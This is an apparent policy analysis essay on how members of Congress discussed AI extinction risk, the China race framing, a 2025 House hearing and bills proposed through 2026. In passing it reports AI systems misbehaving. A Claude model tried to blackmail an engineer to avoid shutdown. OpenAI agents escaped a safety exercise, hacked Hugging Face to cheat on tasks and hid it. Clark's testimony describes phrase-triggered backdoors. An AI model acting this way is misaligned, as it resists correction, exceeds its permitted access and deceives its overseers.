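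Trump made the race official policy that July with an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The same day, he signed an order to speed up permits for data centers. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC13 Houston, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help with the risks.

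Trump's allies have made milder and harsher versions of this argument. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said in interviews that weekend that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", but that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. In July, Rep. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, argued against heavy regulation in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), writing that the race depended on smart policy rather than government control.

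After Bernie Sanders invited the Chinese researchers to Capitol Hill, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent redefined safety, saying the "real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft. By this definition, a senator who wants to cooperate with China on safety is making Americans less safe.

The *Washington Examiner* article went further, alleging that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centers through Sanders. Sanders explained his position by writing that he couldn't understand how anyone could ignore leading scientists who say that AI might escape human control, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Most politicians would rather not have to answer such an accusation.

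In September, however, the White House adviser David Sacks told the companies' leaders that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Sacks was probably calling their bluff. But if American companies had taken his advice while China carried on, they would have given up the lead that Trump wanted to protect.

Republicans who break with the president on AI risk pressure from the White House and a low score from the group Sacks backs. Trump's most loyal voters were also more willing than most Americans to let AI development continue.

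With the wider public, staying close to Trump on AI may be the greater risk. In September 2026 the CNN analyst Harry Enten put Trump's net approval on AI at -34, down from about -25 in March. Among independents it was -61. In Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026), Enten advised Republican candidates to distance themselves from the president on AI and data centers. Much of that disapproval probably comes from concerns about jobs and data centers, so it doesn't show that voters reject the argument about China.

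Republicans have also opposed the president safely when they did it together. In June 2025, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul asked the Senate majority leader to remove a pause on state AI laws from the president's budget bill, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At least three more Republican senators were unhappy with the pause, and within days nearly the whole Senate voted to drop it. A Republican who opposed a president over extinction risk would have fewer allies.

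### How often members of Congress mention China

*What Washington Says About AGI*, Zephaniah Roe's project on members' AI statements, scored each member from 0 to 100 on how far China drives their position. A score of 0 meant that the member didn't mention China or thought it irrelevant. A member who cited China as one reason among several scored 50. A score of 100 meant that China was the member's only motive and that the member treated an AI race as a serious concern.

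Roe concluded that both parties were "fixated on China". Most members with a record on AI had the rivalry with China in mind when they talked about the technology, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about that rivalry. He published the scores as a plot, without averages. He thought the distribution looked strange, perhaps because the scale described only three points. The score of 0 is hard to interpret because it covers both members who had considered and rejected the China argument and members who had never raised it.

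A high score didn't rule out fear of catastrophe. Roe listed Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as concerned about safety and "still very focused on US-China relations". Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was mostly worried about losing to China, so Republicans aren't the only ones who see AI mainly as a race.

### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Congress's most open early discussion of loss of control took place at a hearing about beating China, where Torres and Beall spoke. The hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by describing a new Cold War and "the space race of the 21st century".

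Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, spoke next. He showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, then played a clip he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*. He said it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Although the film's machines belong to no country, he went straight on to say that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. He then said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", and announced a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values.

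A congressman might have feared ridicule for playing that clip at an ordinary hearing, but at this one he could present it as a warning about a foreign threat.

Beall then told the committee that the United States was in two races, one against China for commercial and military power and one to build superintelligence. He called the second race "humanity against time" and said that anyone who built superintelligence might lose control of it. He wanted a classified program to test for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing.

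Beall was more careful in his spoken testimony than in his written statement, which said that a treaty might be necessary. He didn't use the word "treaty" when he spoke, and he assured members that he wasn't suggesting "Facebook friend requests". He may just have been short of time, but a witness who wants to negotiate with China has good reason to sound tough in front of that committee.

Four of the fourteen members who spoke, two from each party, raised the possibility of AI acting against its makers or beyond their control. One of them, Florida Republican Neal Dunn, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off. Clark told Dunn not to worry, because American companies publish such research, whereas nobody would know if a Chinese model behaved the same way. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

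Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, went furthest, calling superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, with consequences for everyone "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including America, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

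Moran, too, described systems that would soon do their own research, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". But he asked how the United States could harness that ability while keeping it from China, and what line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when a system can build its own successors, and he didn't limit that to Chinese systems. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and finished by repeating that America had to win.

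Other exchanges were less encouraging for anyone who wanted to discuss catastrophe. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but he concluded that the country had to win. He asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down, and Mahnken said "Absolutely." Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about his colleagues' links to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid for AI fellows in Congress, and how Anthropic made sure everyone was "on that same page". Clark answered that the company's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology.

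### Whether talk of China blocks the warning

Observers disagreed about the hearing. Transformer wrote that members showed an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Zvi thought some questions were excellent, but that most of the session was rhetoric that assumed winning was what mattered. He also criticized Clark for playing down the danger.

Both readings fit the transcript. The subject of China made it respectable for four members to ask about AI beyond human control, but only Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda clearly treated a global catastrophe as a reason for rules or oversight. Dunn was concerned about his banking data, and Moran began by asking about uncontrollable research but ended up asking how to deny it to China.

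The committee included members who worry about catastrophe. Of the 16 members who attended the hearing, three (Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran) were among the 11 members of Congress whom Roe counted as concerned about safety seven months later. Some of that overlap may be circular, because Roe's search could have found their remarks at the hearing. Tokuda's entry in particular rested on very few statements.

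Moran's later record also suggests that discussing China can lead officials to discuss catastrophic risk. By November 2026 he was helping to launch a House caucus whose stated concerns include loss of control. In Dusty Johnson's questions, by contrast, a frightening account of AI became one more reason to hurry. Discussing China probably makes it easier for officials to mention loss of control but harder to propose anything that might cause delay.

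### Winning safely, controlling chips or negotiating

Moran answers the charge by arguing that the United States can win the race without being reckless. He addresses fellow Republicans in an essay for Transformer, *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. His position lets a Republican talk about danger without breaking with Trump. But it is vulnerable to the question Johnson put to Clark, because someone who promises both speed and safety will eventually have to say which comes first.

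Export controls on chips postpone that choice. If China can't buy enough advanced chips, the United States can give up part of its lead to work on safety. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth roughly $2 billion, into China in 2024. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require chips to have location verification. Beall also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services.

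Export controls have limits, however. Torres had heard that the chips China could still buy after the 2022 rules had less computing power but more memory bandwidth than the best American ones. Mahnken expected Chinese companies to get better at making their own. Beall warned that when an American company publishes a powerful model, Chinese companies can download it. Export controls also would not stop an American company from losing control of its own system.

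Supporting chip export controls does give an official who is worried about AI a good reply to the charge. Trump's administration had itself licensed some chip sales to China, although none had shipped by mid-September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A member of Congress who warns of catastrophe but also wants to block those sales is hard to portray as soft on China.

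Sanders, who also wants to ban superintelligence, offers the boldest answer, which is to get China to slow down too. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked the two governments to let scientists share information and agree on red lines for dangerous behavior, to make sure models are safe, and to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence. In September he appealed to Trump as a "great deal maker" and compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026).

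In the spring, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation. At the 2025 hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, had suggested an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. But Moulton was worried about what China might do, and he thought America had to be ahead before it could set terms. Sanders put the danger from AI itself first, which leaves him more exposed to the charge of ceding ground to China.

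The idea has some support outside the left. The *Washington Examiner*, which had published the allegation against Sanders, also ran an opinion article calling for a Trump-Xi treaty. *Tech insiders are building bunkers* argues that reckless competition is making people more likely to lose control of AI. Reagan's example should appeal especially to conservatives, since few people accuse him of being soft on Moscow.

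### What pollsters ask voters about China

In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, far more adults gave high priority to human control of AI than to competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

Quinnipiac came closer that month when it found strong support for safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But it didn't ask whether people would still want those standards if China caught up as a result. Opponents would make that claim in attack ads, so support could be weaker than the poll suggests.

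In a better poll, researchers would tell one group of voters that strict rules might let China take the lead, then ask whether they still wanted the rules. They would ask a second group the same question, but add a promise that China would accept the rules too. The difference between the two groups would show how much support an official could lose because of the charge, and how much of that loss a treaty would prevent.

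### How near a verifiable agreement is

An agreement with China would largely answer the claim that China won't slow down, provided each country could verify the other's compliance. Counting chips and inspecting data centers would probably be the easiest part of verification, because the most capable models need many chips and a lot of power. Moolenaar's location checks are meant to catch smugglers, but inspectors might adapt the same technology to verify an agreement.

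Checking that a finished model is safe would be much harder. Clark told the committee that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase triggers different behavior. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for this. A treaty limiting computing power would therefore be easier to enforce than one requiring safe behavior.

Governments have taken only small steps so far. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* calls this agreement narrow and non-binding, but adds that Washington and Beijing had achieved even less on other common problems in the previous 15 years. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but did not sign an agreement.

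Trump and Xi met again in Washington that September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a new line of communication. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, described a more modest result: the two sides would keep talking and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative said there were no specific new developments on AI, and Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries shared a risk but that their rivalry would make it hard to deal with.

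A treaty with inspections is therefore not close. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) called significant global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. The talks have still made the charge somewhat easier to answer. A Republican accused of helping China by wanting to discuss AI's dangers with Beijing can reply that Trump has done so twice.

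## What the warnings of September 2026 changed

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Congress faces more problems than it has time for, and most get worse slowly enough that members can put them off. Members can't put off responding to an oil spill or a school shooting, because everyone hears the news at once and reporters want a reaction the same day. People who drafted a bill years earlier may find that their colleagues now want to read it.

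Democrats and Republicans now work together most often when there is a crisis, according to Solender. In 2021 and 2022, soon after the pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending and the first major gun safety law in decades, each with votes from both parties.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was an unusual focusing event because nobody was hurt and his main claim was not new. As Axios noted, Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 percent. Members of Congress therefore learned little that week about what AI might do, but they did learn that people inside a leading company believed the warnings and that millions of voters had just heard those people say so. The episode is a rough test of the explanations for officials' silence.

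### A summer of incidents

In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents coordinated and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies.

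In September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and co-founders, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In response, the Office of Rep. Whitesides announced a bill that would have the government's AI testing center track how well AI systems can develop their own successors.

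On 23 July Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to a release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The release's headline refers to systems "that can cause catastrophic harm". *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the July incident and added that it would let the government order a shutdown.

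Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has set safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders's office compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

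The bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to the summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second definition is closer to AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. Regulators could conceivably apply the ban to a product already in use, so some members who oppose superintelligence may still find the bill too sweeping.

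Five days after that announcement, Coxon quit. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares to speak publicly. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The next day Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better ways of aligning it.

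### Who spoke, and in what words

Solender reported that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. Nobody seems to have published a complete list from that week, but journalists quoted enough members to show how much their language varied.

The table sorts ten of them by whether they used catastrophic framing. Most quotations come from Solender, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) and Common Dreams. The quotation from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, comes from *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

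| Member | What the member said or wanted | Catastrophic framing? |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (I) | AI's builders admit it "could threaten the future of humanity"; ban superintelligence | Yes |
| Greg Casar (D) | "This is an emergency"; hold hearings and pass the ban | Yes, given the reasons he gave for the bill |
| Adam Schiff (D) | "existential threat to humankind"; pass legislation | Yes |
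| Chris Murphy (D) | Companies are in a "blind race to build a death machine first" | Probably |
| Don Beyer (D) | Such warnings should persuade colleagues to regulate swiftly | Borderline |
| Ted Cruz (R) | The risks are "dangerous and frightening"; set guardrails | Borderline |
| Mark Kelly (D) | "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously" | No |
| Anna Paulina Luna (R) | Hold a special session on AI and the country's future | No |
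| Johnny Olszewski (D) | Congress should "act with urgency" | No |
| Joe Morelle (D) | "one of our top priorities in the next Congress" | No |

Only three of the ten quoted members clearly qualify, and none of the three is a Republican. Reporters tend to quote the most striking remarks, so the share was probably lower among all the members who spoke. The classification is strict, however. Kelly and Olszewski were reacting to Coxon's warning about extinction, so they could ask for action without repeating it.

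Cruz, a Texas Republican, is harder to place because he also talked about legislation to address AI's "catastrophic risks". In Washington that phrase can describe something much smaller than the end of humanity. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, used it for the risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A bad train crash could injure that many people, so a politician who promises to prevent catastrophic risk may have an accident of that size in mind.

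Schiff's essay is the most informative of the ten statements, because he mentioned several of the supposed barriers and spoke anyway. He wrote that he was "far from an expert", called the loss of control over AI agents "science fiction come to life", and said that the country could not afford to cede ground to China. He also wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, so he didn't learn of it from Coxon's post, which instead gave him an occasion to discuss it.

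### Four days in session

None of this produced a law before the election. The House had four days left in session before a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use one of them for a narrow bill on data centers. In a television interview on 13 September, he said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" in a written statement and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced.

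Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to vote on their bill, which would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Both senators had worried early about the danger to humanity, but they made a more modest case to the leaders, writing that rogue agents had removed any doubt about AI's ability to "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". Perhaps they judged that hacking, which had already happened, would persuade their leaders more than the risk of extinction.

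Senate Republicans were more willing to act than Johnson was. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned his own shutdown bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, worked on a safety bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report that Coxon's resignation was the main reason for that effort. People familiar with the talks thought the effort was the only realistic chance of passing a safety law before the midterms.

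Still, senators told Stanciuc that none of the bills then under discussion was moving. The committee responsible for commerce and technology, which Cruz leads, had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months, according to Paul Williams, a policy advocate quoted by Common Dreams. Sanders instead arranged a closed briefing for senators with Hinton and others.

AI bills were already delayed in the House before September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. It was evidently easier to find members who would support AI rules in committee than to get House leaders to schedule a vote.

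### What lasted until December

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies, whose commitments under it are voluntary. His administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title doesn't mean that he had accepted the warnings about superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Companies could agree to an audit whether or not the president believed in the danger.

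Meanwhile, members of Congress wrote stronger bills. Hashim and colleagues compared three that were under discussion by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists the bills' sponsors, as named by Hashim and colleagues and the members' offices.

| Bill | Named sponsors | Main controls |
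|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Government approval before release, testing by independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Testing by independent organisations, no binding federal safety standards |

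That makes four Democrats and one Republican. The FRONTIER Act had more Republican support in July. Obernolte was then its lead sponsor, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, was one of five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December Obernolte had not joined the revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking.

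He may have held back because of state laws rather than discomfort with talk of catastrophe. Roll Call (2026) reported that his June draft with Trahan would have overridden such laws for three years. The July bill was also meant to replace a patchwork of state rules, and Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, cited this as a reason for supporting it in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

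The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act described the danger mildly in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs mentioned public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said AI companies should be able to show "they've done their homework". Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". None of them mentioned extinction or permanent loss of control, although Beyer has talked about the end of humanity elsewhere.

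The SAFE AI Act addresses loss of control more directly than the other two bills. It would let the government's testing center require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism was that most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

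In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff announced the MONITOR Act as a way to oversee the "most dangerous" AI development. His September essay had been much blunter. Trahan's interest in frontier AI began with security. LawAI reports that she decided to support the June draft months before Coxon spoke, after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

From September to December, the proposals became stricter while the sponsors' language became calmer. The sponsors may have been less willing to talk about extinction once the news had moved to other subjects. They may also have been trying to win votes, since most laws need 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican can support an audit more comfortably than a prediction that Trump has called a hoax.

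### What the timing suggests

Dozens of members spoke within three days of Coxon's post, even though staffing, campaign money and the rivalry with China stayed much the same. Those barriers can't have been enough to keep these members silent.

This reasoning applies only to the members who spoke. Suppose a senator weighs the attention a warning about AI would bring her against the risk of hostile advertising. The week's news made the attention worth more, so she speaks, even though the advertising worries her as much as it did in August. A more cautious colleague may still keep quiet because of it. Donors could therefore have discouraged both senators from speaking, but after the news they deterred only the second.

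The small number of Republicans suggests that some barrier remained in their party. They had seen the same news as Democrats, but a Republican who repeated the extinction claim after 10 September was contradicting Trump, who said that day that he wasn't concerned about it. Cruz, who had been one of Washington's loudest advocates for beating China, avoided this problem by calling for guardrails, which he could do without giving up that position. Other Republicans may not have believed Coxon, or may have known that their voters worry less about extinction than Democrats' voters do.

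The July statement helps show whether Congress had been quiet because credible warnings were lacking or because they got little attention. Its 1,300 signers included company heads and far outnumbered the insiders who spoke up in September, but no comparable burst of comment from Congress seems to have followed. If members had mainly been waiting to hear from credible experts, the statement should have moved more of them. Coxon had a much larger audience and said more bluntly that AI could kill everyone, whereas the signers had asked for tools to control the pace of AI development.

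That comparison suggests that attention, and the safety of commenting on something everyone is already discussing, mattered more than new evidence. Credibility probably mattered too. Hubinger's agreement made it harder to treat Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, and Sanders relied on the insiders' authority when he attributed the warning to "the very people building this technology".

### What confuses the test

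The summer's incidents may have made Coxon's warning believable, and he might have drawn little notice if he had resigned a year earlier. Members who ignored the hacking in July may have remembered it in September, when an insider told them what it could lead to. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards, citing both the "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and the whistleblowers in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal mentioned only the incidents in the lines that Solender quoted.

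Members had announced the shutdown bill, the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban before Coxon spoke, so he did not prompt the proposals, although he helped their sponsors get a hearing.

The election was eight weeks away, which gave Democrats a reason to speak that had little to do with AI. Republicans controlled both chambers, so they were responsible for any failure to act. Morelle, a New York Democrat, said they should be ashamed of having done "absolutely nothing", and Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, accused Johnson of not caring. The House was also in recess that week, so members could call for action without casting a vote that might offend somebody.

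Campaigning can't fully explain members' interest in the subject, because they kept working on it after the election. The SAFE AI outline, the House caucus on AI safety and the revised FRONTIER Act all appeared on 19 November, more than two weeks later. But Democrats had just won both chambers and could expect to control the agenda in January, so they still had a partisan reason to look ready.

The effect of the warnings is hardest to separate from the effect of the companies' own behavior. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements, and the company emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now", LaCasse reported. This struck Landsman, who said that everyone, "including the industry", wanted regulation. The super PACs had as much money as before, but members now had less reason to think that calling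 for rules would anger the whole industry. Some donors may have seemed less threatening that week even though their plans hadn't changed. Brockman, for instance, was president of OpenAI, which was asking for rules, and a main backer of Leading the Future, which was campaigning against state AI laws.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Lawmakers who felt freer to speak in September because the industry seemed to agree with them could still face the industry's opposition over the details of a bill.
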